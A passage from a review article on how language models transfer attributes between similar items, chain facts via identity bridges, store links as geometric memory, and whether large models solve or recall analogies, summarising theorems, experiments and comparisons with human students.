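where o(1) stands for a quantity that approaches zero as the model gets larger. The vectors line up before the model learns anything about furniture, so nothing pulls them apart while they do.

In Theorem 3, the model first learns that a chair is for resting and that a sofa is furniture, and only later that a sofa is for resting. Then

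cos(V·a, V·a′) = o(1) and test error = 1 − 1/N,

which is the error rate of guessing. In the first stage, the chair's vector moves towards "resting" and the sofa's towards "furniture". These directions have nothing to do with each other, so the two vectors stay nearly perpendicular. The model can still learn the last fact by adjusting the answer vector for "resting", without making the sofa any more like the chair. By the end it has learned the same three facts as in Theorem 2, but it fails every test except by luck.

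The staged training partly builds this failure in. Once V is frozen, no later fact can align the hidden vectors. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained models in the ordinary way, with every part adjusting at once. A one-layer model with a non-linear function reached a similarity of 0.44 when it learned the similarity last, so the vectors did move closer, but it still got only 0.67 percent of the test questions right. The pattern was the same in GPT-2, a 12-layer Transformer that they trained from scratch on the artificial facts:

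| Training | One-layer model: similarity | One-layer model: correct | GPT-2: similarity | GPT-2: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (κ = 3) | 0.92 | 100% | 0.995 | 100% |
| Attribute last | 0.97 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Similarity last | 0.00 | 0% | 0.43 | 0.7% |

The theory also covers deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with nothing non-linear in between. Theorem 6 applies to such a network with L layers when every matrix starts as the identity (which leaves its input unchanged) and the layers are trained one at a time. Each layer adds a small component in the direction of the right answer, e_y, so after l layers the vector for an input x with answer y is roughly x + (l/L)e_y. If we ignore constants, two perpendicular inputs with the same answer then have a similarity of (l/L)²/(1 + (l/L)²), which is 0.2 halfway through the network and 0.5 at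 the end. The theorem guarantees only that similarity hardly ever falls from layer to layer and ends up well above zero. The group found the same increase with depth in GPT-2. This result shows that similarity can build up gradually, but it doesn't prove that a deep network transfers attributes.

### Fine-tuned language models

To find out whether training order matters in pretrained models, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a large model from Google, generate groups of everyday facts. One group pairs eagles with hawks (both capable of hunting, both birds of prey) and another pairs boots with sneakers. They fine-tuned three models on these facts, which means that they continued the training of models that had already learned from ordinary text. The table gives the share of correct answers, with feature similarity in brackets:

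| Training | Llama-3-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 73% (0.82) | 85% (0.85) | 84% (0.38) |
| Attribute last | 86% (0.80) | 72% (0.80) | 75% (0.38) |
| Similarity last | 53% (0.64) | 33% (0.75) | 34% (0.27) |

Learning the similarity last was worst in all three models, by 20 to 52 percentage points. Joint training was better than learning the attribute last in the two Qwen models but not in Llama, and the theory gives no reason to expect a difference there.

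The similarity scores are weaker evidence. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, similarity fell only from 0.80 to 0.75 between the two sequential orders, while accuracy fell from 72 to 33 percent. With the similarity last, Qwen-2.5-1.5B also had more similar vectors than Llama but much lower accuracy. The group points out that the hidden vectors of language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated items have similar vectors.

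In Qwen-3-8B, the similarity of whole hidden vectors separated the three conditions even less. The figures in the table come from a narrower measure, which uses only the top 20 percent of feed-forward activations at the tokens that express the relation. This measure puts the conditions in the predicted order, but the group adopted it because the original measure had not separated them well. A researcher who is free to choose which activations to compare could probably find some that fit, so the result would be more convincing if the same measure also worked on new models without adjustment.

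The accuracy figures may overstate transfer, because a pretrained model already knows that a chair is furniture and may answer correctly without any transfer. The tables give no scores from before fine-tuning, which would show how often this happens. Prior knowledge can't easily explain the differences between the three training orders, since all three use the same facts, but forgetting could. A model that learns the similarity last spends its final stage on sentences about resting and hunting, and may forget some of what it learned earlier about categories. If it no longer calls a sofa furniture, it has no attribute to transfer to the chair. Testing the attribute facts at the end of training would settle whether forgetting is the cause.

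### Transfer of made-up attributes

Arbitrary labels avoid the problem of prior knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that pretrained models already know, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer a random label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the models on sentences about an invented novel in which the emblem of Italy shows the crab, and tested them on places left out of the fine-tuning data. The models never saw the rule that links continents to animals. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can get Munich right only by using something the two cities have in common. The models learn the similarity in pretraining and the attribute later, in fine-tuning, which is the favourable order.

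All 11 models learned the labels of the training items perfectly, but their success on new items varied greatly between the 70 relations. To explain this, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the hidden vector of the place name before fine-tuning. Within each model, this accuracy correlated with success on new items at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could state the original fact, how common the items were in text, and the numbers of items and answers. The model's ability to state the fact correlated less strongly with success on new items, at 0.63 to 0.74.

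So a model can have learned that Munich is in Europe and still not extend the label to it. This supports the view that transfer depends on how the vectors are arranged and not only on which facts the model has learned. It may also explain why raw similarity did so poorly in the larger models of Xu and colleagues. Cosine similarity compares the whole vectors of two items, while a probe picks out the direction that matters for one property. The label can transfer between Paris and Munich even if their vectors differ in many other ways, as long as the model stores "in Europe" in the same direction for both. However, the evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the vectors to see whether transfer changed with them.

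A mechanism that spreads attributes among similar items will also spread them where they don't belong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models on invented people. Every person had one fact, such as a city of residence, and a fifth of them also had a second, such as a language. The models had to supply the second fact for everyone else. When the pairing was real, as with Paris and French, the models ranked the right answer at or very near the top. But they also learned pairings with no causal basis, such as country of residence and programming language.

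The models learned the four made-up pairings less well than the real one. The score was the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best. A model that had learned only which five candidates were of the right type would average 2. The averages were between 0 and 0.13 for the real pairing and between 0.15 and 4.55 for the made-up ones, with 17 of those 20 below 2. Prior knowledge probably helped with the real pairing and hindered some of the others, one of which paired cities with the wrong languages. Bartha's point that an analogy is only as strong as its shared features are relevant therefore applies here. Feature resemblance includes no check for relevance, so any such check would have to come from what the model already knows.

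Huang and colleagues also explain why training fills in a missing fact at all. In their one-layer model, two matrices in succession turn an input into scores, and their product works like a table with a row for each item and a column for each answer. Among the tables that fit the training facts, gradient descent (the usual training method) favours one with a small nuclear norm. This is the sum of the table's singular values, and it is small when the rows repeat a few patterns. In the furniture example, the untrained entry is x:

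| | resting | furniture |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 1 | x |
| sofa | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this table is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). It is 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the table that stores the three known facts with the smallest nuclear norm also makes the chair furniture. If training instead kept the sum of the squared entries, 3 + x², small, it would leave x at 0. We would expect this tendency if the model learned the product as a single matrix. The group did find that a model with two separate matrices makes the inference and one with a single combined matrix doesn't, even though both start from the same architecture.

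### Turning a chain into an analogy

Xu and colleagues obtain chaining from analogy by a substitution. The premises of an analogy are a → b, a′ → b and a′ → c, and the conclusion is a → c. If a′ is b itself, the premises become

a → b, b → b and b → c.

The outer two are the premises of an ordinary chain, and the middle one is an identity bridge. In the family example, the chain needs "Carol's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Alice", and the bridge adds "Bob is Bob".

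The bridge is necessary, even though it looks trivial, because the model uses one vector to read "Bob" and another to score "Bob" as an answer. Without it, the fact about Carol's father moves Carol's hidden vector towards the answer vector for Bob, while the fact about Bob's mother moves Bob's towards the answer vector for Alice. Carol's and Bob's hidden vectors end up no more alike than those of the chair and the sofa did when the model learned their similarity too late. The bridge gives Bob the same answer as Carol, which aligns their hidden vectors, and the model then transfers the fact about Bob's mother to Carol.

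Theorem 4 states that a model trained with bridges answers every two-step question correctly, and that the similarity between a and b approaches 1. The theorem requires extra copies of the first facts and the bridges, so that the second facts don't pull b too far away. Theorem 5 states that a model trained without bridges fits its training facts equally well, but the similarity stays near 0 and the model does no better than guessing. In the experiments, GPT-2 answered 99.7 percent of the two-step questions correctly with bridges and none without them. The one-layer model scored 100 percent with bridges and 1.7 percent without them.

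### Independent experiments with identity bridges

The idea of the identity bridge comes from a separate group, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025). In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, they trained models on single facts only and tested them on two-step questions that contained both relations, as in "Carol, father, mother". They first took a GPT-2 model trained without bridges and used its hidden state after "Carol, father", which should represent Bob, to replace "Bob" in the question "Bob, mother". The model completely failed to find the answer. Their GPT-2 uses the same vectors for reading and scoring tokens, so sharing them isn't enough by itself to connect the two facts.

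Adding the bridges made two-step answers possible in every architecture they tried. That included a model so simple that it just adds up the vectors of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. The proof for this simple model also relies on the nuclear norm, and the small table from before shows the idea:

| | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the lower left corner is the bridge, and the nuclear norm is again smallest when x is 1. If we remove the bridge and call that entry y, the norm is 2 whenever x and y are equal and between −1 and 1. Leaving both entries at 0 then gives the same norm as filling both in, so minimizing the norm gives the model no reason to connect Carol with Alice. The full proof covers many chains and competing answers. Under an assumption about the form of the solution, it shows that the right answer gets the highest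 score with bridges, provided there are enough entities, but that another answer scores higher without them.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this solution is a shortcut. The model stores a direct association between Carol and Alice instead of finding Bob and then looking up his mother. This works if Carol appears in only one chain, but with several first relations Carol has several associated answers, and the model has to choose between them. Accuracy fell steadily as the group raised the number of first relations from one to nine. Models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma were near perfect with one relation but declined just as GPT-2 and the simple adding model did.

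Each bridge also helped only with its own entity. When the group removed or corrupted some of the bridges, accuracy closely followed the proportion that remained, so the models hadn't learned a general rule that an entity is the same thing whether it appears as an answer or as an input. Longer chains were harder, and the simple model needed two-step examples as well as single facts and bridges to answer three-step questions. A possible reason is that bridges can make the features of a resemble those of b, and the features of b resemble those of c, but a and c may still share no answer that would make their features similar.

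### Whether chaining is a kind of analogy

The substitution is valid algebra, and the theorems show that one mechanism can handle both tasks. They don't show that the tasks are the same, because the mechanism ignores a difference in meaning. A chair and a sofa share a property, since people use both for resting, but Carol and Bob don't share one, because the two facts are that Carol's father is Bob and that Bob is Bob. The proof uses different relation tokens for these facts, and the vectors still line up because the updates depend on the answer and not on the relation that led to it.

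The same would happen with unrelated facts. If the training data also contained "Sunday, day for → resting", Sunday's vector in the simplified model would move towards those of the chair and the sofa, and the model would tend to classify Sunday as furniture. This follows from how the updates work, though nobody seems to have tested it. At least in this model, things have similar features when they have the same answer, which is a looser kind of similarity than Bartha or Gentner mean.

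Xu and colleagues also use an unusual test question, (a, r₂), which leaves out the first relation. They ask "Carol, mother" instead of "Who is the mother of Carol's father?", and the expected answer is Alice, Carol's grandmother. This causes no conflict in the artificial data, because r₂ never applies to a directly. In a real family Carol also has a mother, and a model that treated Carol as similar to Bob would confuse the two women. Genuine chaining requires keeping Carol and Bob distinct and using "father" to get from one to the other.

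One version of alignment does this. Lin and colleagues found that with small starting weights or strong weight decay, the hidden state after "Carol, father" gradually approached the hidden state for "Bob". The phrase "Carol's father" resembles Bob, but Carol alone need not. Both interventions recovered much of the accuracy that the models had lost with many relations. The aligned vector here represents the intermediate result of a chain, so calling it an analogy between two similar people adds nothing.

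Conversely, the analogy could be described as a chain from chair to resting, back to sofa, and on to furniture. This needs a reverse lookup from "resting" to "sofa", which the training doesn't reward. But the reverse step isn't needed when many items share the property. In the experiment by Mehri and Schütze, at least four training items per continent had the same label, so a model could learn in effect that Europe goes with "crab" and then chain from Munich to Europe to crab. This would be easier when "Europe" is easy to read from Munich's vector. We therefore can't tell from successful transfer which description is right, and in such cases there may be no fact of the matter beyond what the vectors do.

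The most defensible conclusion is that transfer between similar items and chaining can both use aligned vectors, and that the same alignment is enough for both in a restricted case, when each item has one first relation and the question leaves it out. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to their stylised setting. Their claim doesn't contradict Minegishi and colleagues, who compare chaining with a different kind of analogy.

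### Whether models need explicit bridges

The proof that bridges are necessary (Theorem 5) covers only a one-block model trained on single facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes models that learned to chain without bridges. Its 8-layer Transformer trained on 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step examples. The two-step examples used 95 percent of the single facts, and the other 5 percent appeared only by themselves. The model eventually answered all new two-step questions correctly if both facts came from the larger group. It also improved noticeably when only the second fact came from that group. When the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance.

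The paper traces this failure to a division of labour between layers. The lower layers correctly worked out the middle entity, but the upper layers had seen the second fact only in single-fact questions. In those questions the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers had learned to pass it on rather than look up another fact. The remedy was to run the same four layers twice, which forces the model to use one format for what it reads and what it works out. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when the second fact had appeared only in single-fact questions, and to 84 percent when this was true of both facts. With a Llama-style model the figures were 83 and 54 percent. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy was between 62 and 79 percent across the two architectures.

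This training includes no examples like "Bob is Bob", but repeating the layers has a similar effect. The similarity between the model's representation of the middle entity when it works that entity out and when it reads it as an input rose from about 0 to 0.81. So a model doesn't need explicit bridges if something else makes its intermediate results usable as inputs. Two-step examples do this for the facts they contain, while shared layers do it more widely.

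For pretrained models, Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary text already supplies the bridges, because models learn to copy. Checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, were consistently good at repeating the middle entities of two-step questions. They also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then gave them prompts that skipped the first relation, such as a novel followed by "was born in the city of". Even in these ungrammatical prompts, the probability of the author's birthplace rose sharply where fine-tuning had made the model answer the full two-step question correctly, but only slightly where the model still got it wrong. This looks like the direct association seen in the small models, though the result doesn't show that copying caused it.

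The ability to copy a name can't be enough for a model to chain facts about it. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could presumably repeat any name they were given, yet they failed to combine separately learned facts without written steps. Their loss on questions that required this stayed near the level for random answers throughout training. A model can repeat a name by attending to it in the prompt, without its stored facts about that name becoming available for chaining.

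The entity-by-entity effect in the small models may reconcile these findings. A pretrained model has seen familiar names in many roles, which may have connected their uses as answers with their uses as inputs. It has had no chance to form that connection for an invented name like "Hay". This would fit Llama 3 8B's partial success on two-step questions whose middle entity was familiar, such as a programming language. Adding bridges for half of the invented names and comparing the two halves would test the idea directly.

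## Many-step answers reached without taking the steps

With identity bridges, a model can connect Carol directly to Alice without finding Bob first. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortcut over much longer chains. After memorising single links, the models could name an item up to eight links away without writing the intermediate steps. This complicates Minegishi and colleagues' contrast between chaining local steps and the "leap" of analogy, because here a model leaps to the far end of a chain.

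### Associative and geometric memory

The explanation of the shortcut depends on how a model stores its facts. Suppose the facts form a graph, in which the items are nodes and each known link joins two of them. Let f(u)[v] be the score that the model gives to v after reading u. In associative memory,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where Φ(u) is the vector for u and W is a matrix that stores the links. The vectors are random or perpendicular to one another, so they only serve as keys for looking things up in W. In geometric memory,

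f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

The vectors have to encode which items belong together, because there is no separate table. In a lay summary of the paper, the group compares associative memory to a table that lists each country next to a neighbouring one, and geometric memory to an atlas.

In a path of four nodes, A–B–C–D, the training data might contain only the three links between neighbours. For associative memory, we can give each node its own dimension, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. W then has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. For geometric memory, we can place the four vectors on a quarter of the unit circle at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so that each score is the cosine of the angle between two nodes' vectors.

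| Score after reading A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both models rank B above C and D, so both have memorised the link from A to B. In associative memory, a single comparison with A doesn't distinguish C from D. The model has to apply W twice to reach C and three times to reach D. In geometric memory, a single comparison shows that C is closer to A than D is, although A never appeared with either of them in training.

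### The path-star task

To find out which kind of memory real models develop, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph in which thousands of separate paths of equal length start from one root. Given a leaf (the node at the far end of a path), the model has to produce the path from the root to that leaf. It trains on every link in the graph as a two-token sequence, in both directions, and on complete paths for 75 percent of the leaves. It is tested on the other 25 percent, whose paths appeared in training only as single links.

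The first step away from the root is the hard one. After that, every node has only one continuation, which the model has memorised. But the root may have 10,000 continuations, and only the leaf shows which one is right. The model could find it by working back from the leaf, since every node has just one predecessor. On a path of 10 nodes, that takes eight lookups, all of which the model has to do before it produces the first step.

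Ordinary training helps little with this. When the model learns to predict the third node of a path, its input already contains the correct second node, so it only has to learn to follow one link. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) called this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people. They designed the original task, which put a new graph into every prompt, and Transformers did no better than guessing even on tiny graphs. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models can solve this task if trained to predict several tokens ahead.

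If the model stored its links associatively, it would have to learn the whole series of lookups from the final answer alone. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this should take time exponential in the path's length. For example, if each step could be any of 10 operations, eight steps would allow 100 million combinations. All the wrong combinations give about equally bad answers, so the loss stays about the same even as the model gets closer to the right one.

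This intuition isn't proven for this task, but some experiments support it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that longer chains required exponentially more training data, and that starting with easier problems reduced this need but didn't remove it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze their Transformer's embeddings at arbitrary values, so that the nodes' vectors couldn't move into a useful arrangement. The model failed the path-star task even after 50,000 passes through the data, which the group calls preliminary evidence.

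### What the models learned

With trainable embeddings, a 12-layer Transformer found the paths to new leaves with up to 100 percent accuracy. The graphs had 5,000 paths of 5 nodes, 10,000 of 6 nodes or 10,000 of 10 nodes, counting the root. The paper describes success on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, which fits the six-node paths, but by the same count the graph with ten-node paths has about 90,000. Accuracy varied between graphs but was always far above chance, which is 0.01 or 0.02 percent for the first step.

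The researchers then trained the model on only the links and the first step of each path. Its best accuracy on new leaves was again 100 percent, so it didn't need to learn the later steps to get the first one right. When it trained on full paths, it learned the nodes in no particular order. A model learning to work back from the leaf should have learned the nodes nearest the leaf first.

Mamba, a type of sequence model that doesn't use attention, gave similar results, so the ability doesn't depend on the Transformer's architecture. The Transformer also did better than chance on a harder graph whose paths branch at every node, though it had much more trouble when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

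Reversed links were essential on the large graphs. A Transformer trained only on links pointing away from the root struggled to produce paths in either direction. One trained only on links pointing towards the root could often produce a path from leaf to root but not from root to leaf. This resembles the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to recall B from A cannot recall A from B. On small graphs, links in one direction were enough to produce a geometry, so reversed links may matter mainly for retrieving the answer or for larger tasks.

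Geometric memory would make the first step easy. If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model only has to find the neighbour of the root whose vector is most like the leaf's. The embeddings did have this structure. A leaf's vector was closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths, including for test paths.

As with the aligned domains, finding a useful arrangement doesn't prove that the model uses it. The failure with frozen embeddings suggests that it does, but a more direct test would be to swap the vectors of two leaves and check whether the model's answers swap too. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did something similar for single facts. They trained a one-layer Transformer, froze its feed-forward network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a different set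 of facts. The model could then answer questions about the new facts, even though the network hadn't been retrained. In that model, the facts were evidently in the vectors, and the network only selected the relevant one.

### The memorisation puzzle

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same geometry in models that trained only on single links and never had to find a path, so it can develop without a task that rewards it. When they fine-tuned such models on the first step, accuracy on new leaves was briefly high before falling again. Training on the links alone had therefore produced an arrangement useful for finding paths.

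A lack of room for a lookup table doesn't explain it either. According to an earlier theoretical result, a layer that works with vectors of m numbers can store roughly m² associations. With m = 384, that is about 147,000, more than the roughly 100,000 links in the 50,000-node graph, counting both directions. On small graphs, the researchers confirmed that networks with frozen embeddings could memorise every link associatively under the same training setup.

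Geometric memory also took longer to learn than associative memory in wide networks on small graphs, requiring 100 or more training steps instead of two. Models seem to store the links associatively first and rearrange them geometrically later, as in grokking.

A geometry is not always a shorter description of the facts than a lookup table, which counts against the remaining suggestion, that training gradually compresses them. For a ring of 15 nodes, a lookup table takes about 15 × log₂ 15 ≈ 59 bits if it stores each link in one direction, or 117 for both. Placing the nodes in two dimensions takes about 2 × 15 × log₂ 7.5 ≈ 87 bits. Neither form saves as much space as a general rule saves over a list of examples, because the links follow no rule that would let the model predict one from the others.

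Models arrange their facts geometrically even when a lookup table would be easier to find and about as short, which the group calls the memorisation puzzle. They don't rule out a subtler pressure as the cause. But a small network with larger random starting vectors and a low learning rate ended up with purely associative memory. Raising the learning rate, weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made its memory more geometric.

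### Why smooth patterns survive training

Noroozizadeh and colleagues have a partial explanation from a simpler model, based on a method called Node2Vec. It has one vector per node and scores two nodes by multiplying their vectors, so it has no separate matrix in which to store the links. Each training step changes the vectors by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

V contains the nodes' vectors, one per row, and η is the learning rate. A records which nodes are neighbours, and D records how many each node has, so D⁻¹A gives the true probability of each next node. P gives the model's predictions, so C measures its errors.

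At the start, the vectors are nearly perpendicular. If they are also long enough, each node predicts itself and P is close to the identity matrix. We can then work out C for the path A–B–C–D. Multiplying by C changes only the size of certain patterns of values across the four nodes, which are its eigenvectors:

| Pattern (A, B, C, D) | Eigenvalue of C | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.72, −0.72, −1 | −0.92 | 40% |
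| 1, −1.39, 1.39, −1 | −4.08 | 1.6% |

Each step multiplies a pattern by 1 + η times its eigenvalue. The last column assumes that η is 0.01 and that C stays the same. The pattern that falls steadily from A to D survives much better than the one that changes sign at every node, and it puts the nodes in the right order along a line. The model therefore acquires information about the whole path from training on single links. In practice C changes during training, and the eigenvalues of the smoothest patterns approach zero first, so those patterns stop shrinking. (A nearly constant pattern survives even better but contains no information about position, and it can take over if training continues for too long.)

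The group calls this preference for smooth patterns a spectral bias. Earlier theories attributed it to short vectors, explicit regularisation or training on longer paths, but the simple model shows it without any of them. The derivation is partly informal and relies on the observation that the patterns stay the same throughout training. It also can't explain why geometric memory prevails over associative memory in a Transformer, because the simple model rules out ordinary associative memory from the start. The Transformers' geometry was less orderly than the simple model's, and the researchers conjecture that Transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

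Spectral bias may also help explain why identity bridges, which are statements such as "Bob is Bob", helped the models of Lin and colleagues with two-step questions. In the quarter-circle example, A scores 0.87 with B but 1 with itself, which is wrong if the data never links A to itself. Deeper models can correct this by keeping some of the zigzag patterns, but these put neighbours far apart. When the researchers added links from each node to itself, the zigzags became much weaker and the geometry smoother. They suggest that identity bridges help for the same reason, but they showed this smoothing only in the vectors of a small ring and did not test two-step questions.

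### Whether a leap is a sign of analogy

The path-star results mean that we can't identify analogy by the absence of intermediate steps. Finding the first node on a path is a chaining problem by any definition, since the answer follows from links that share nodes. Yet the model seems to find it by comparing vectors, and "leap" describes only how the model computes the answer.

In both geometric memory and structural alignment, a model trains on local facts, its embeddings become organised in a way that no single fact specifies, and this arrangement lets the model answer questions about items that never appeared together. But geometric memory involves only one structure. The path-star model has to learn which nodes belong to the same path. It never has to match a node on one path to its counterpart on another, and it has no equivalent of the mapping token f.

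Distances within a graph would not be enough for the task of Minegishi and colleagues anyway. In their default setting, every entity links to every other entity in its domain, so all are one step apart. Only the relation labels distinguish the entities, while the links in the path-star graph have no labels. Geometry could still help if the model also treated the labels as nodes. Counterparts such as c and s would then be two steps apart, through a label like r₄ that leads to both, and spectral bias might pull their vectors together. This is speculation, but it would explain how alignment could begin without any analogical facts. The model would still have to learn the displacement from one domain to the other.

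Noroozizadeh and colleagues also distinguish geometric memory from the parallel steps found in word analogies, and say that neither can be reduced to the other.

Geometric memory doesn't remove the need for chaining either. The path-star task always asks the same question about a leaf, so the leaf's vector needs to provide only one distant answer. With 10 kinds of relation, there are 10³ = 1,000 three-step questions about each person. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without written steps, a model must either encode the answers in vectors whose size grows exponentially with the number of steps, or have many more parameters in its layers to look up the individual facts. With written steps, one layer is enough, and the size of the vectors grows only slowly with the length of the chain.

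The evidence for many-step shortcuts comes from models trained from scratch on symbolic graphs of a few shapes. Results in natural language have been mixed. The path-star model succeeded with leaves that had appeared only in single links during training, but the models of Karmim and colleagues failed in what looks like the same situation, with people who had appeared only in single facts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that missing reversed facts, or too little computation before the answer, may explain some of the failures in natural language. Their models trained on links in both directions and had extra "pause" tokens before the answer, which sped up learning.

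## Whether pretrained models solve analogies or recall them

Unlike a small model tested on held-out facts, a large pretrained model may have seen the same analogy, or a very similar one, in training. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such models solve analogies or recall them. Most of their experiments used models from before 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments still show how hard it is to design a test that a model can't pass by recall.

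### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began when Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles on word analogies, digit matrices, letter strings and stories. Digit matrices are text versions of Raven's matrices, a common test of reasoning. A simple one has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 ?, where the answer is 6. Harder ones combine up to three rules, or use logical operations on sets of digits. Webb and colleagues invented the format for their study, so they could be fairly sure that it was not in GPT-3's training data.

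GPT-3 was given no solved examples, but its odds of writing the right answer were 1.9 times those of the 40 students. When it chose from a list of answers, its odds were 6.3 times theirs. The students' scores varied a lot, and the best student solved every problem. The same kinds of problem tended to be hard for both GPT-3 and the students.

In a letter-string problem, the solver sees how one string changes and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people would change i j k l to i j k m. A solver could also replace the last letter with e and answer i j k e, so the researchers counted the answer they considered most abstract as correct. Some problems double the letters, reverse their order or insert distractors. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.8 times those of 57 students, although it did worse when the researchers phrased the problem as a sentence.

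The students clearly won at matching stories by their causal structure, and 15 of the 54 got every one right.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a well-known problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue they pass through. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 didn't suggest this until the prompt included a story about a general who splits his army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the solution again, but it succeeded when they told it to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern. The test was informal, and the solution may well have been in GPT-3's training text, but GPT-3 did not recite it when given the problem alone.

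### One problem in two alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have learned letter-string problems from its training data, since several web pages discuss them. They therefore shuffled the alphabet and put the new order into the prompt. Its first 14 letters are:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

The same problem can be written in both alphabets:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
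|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Question | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

Both versions use strings at the same alphabet positions (1 to 4 in the example and 9 to 12 in the question), so they have the same structure. In the ordinary alphabet, a model could produce m just because "i j k l m" is a common sequence. In the shuffled alphabet, r comes before q, which contradicts almost all of the model's training text. A model that relied on the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s, and one that copied the changed letter would answer t n j w. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a randomly chosen one before.

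The test rules out memorised answers, but a model could still have learned a method for finding the next item in a list from many other texts. Hodel and West published their problems online, so researchers who test newer models need a new shuffle.

Their own problems were a little harder because they used steps of two letters as well as the new alphabet. Given the example x y l k → x y l b, the answer is then t n j a. GPT-3 got less than 10 percent right on four of the six problem types, while 121 students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 stayed near its earlier level only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, neither of which requires producing a new letter.

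Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test with 28 shuffled alphabets, several alphabets made of symbols, and 263 participants. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar and did especially badly with symbols. On problems with an additional complication, such as doubled letters, people got only 36 percent right and no longer had a large advantage over the models.

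Lewis and Mitchell altered the other tasks too. GPT-4 solved 81 percent of the original digit matrices and 79 percent when symbols replaced the digits, which counts against the idea that it depended on familiar numbers. But when any cell in the grid could be missing, instead of only the last, GPT-4 fell to 48 percent, while people stayed above 70 percent. This is possibly because language models are trained to continue text, and filling in the last cell continues the text of the puzzle.

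With the stories, GPT-4 was right all 18 times when the correct story came first but only 13 of 18 times when it came second. People scored 78 percent in either order, below GPT-4's overall 86 percent.

### Analogy or counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that shuffled alphabets test something besides analogy. To see that k → w is a single step, a solver has to work out where both letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. The researchers therefore gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to turn the letters into positions. The example above becomes

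1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5, so 9 10 11 12 → 9 10 11 13,

and the 13th letter is q.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but got 21.7 percent right without it. Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint compared a GPT-4 that could only state its answer with one that could both reason in writing and run code, so the written reasoning might have caused the improvement. In the published version, written reasoning by itself helped somewhat but left GPT-4 well below people, and the version that could run code scored only 22.5 percent when told not to use it.

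Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. A solver needs to know only that q comes after r, not that r is the 12th letter. In their checks, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, even in shuffled alphabets. But naming the letter after k is easier than recognising what kind of step leads from k to w, and an analogy requires both. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time. That supports their explanation, but the figure is strangely low, since the distances ranged only from −2 to 2 and guessing within that range would have been right at least 20 percent of the time.

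The code result shows that the failures did not come from a general inability to solve unfamiliar analogies. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could reason about the shuffled alphabet directly, because the code turned the problem into one about ordinary numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this description but point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms. GPT-4 found the restatement by itself, and finding it is arguably the most analogical part of the solution.

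### An open model and a group of children

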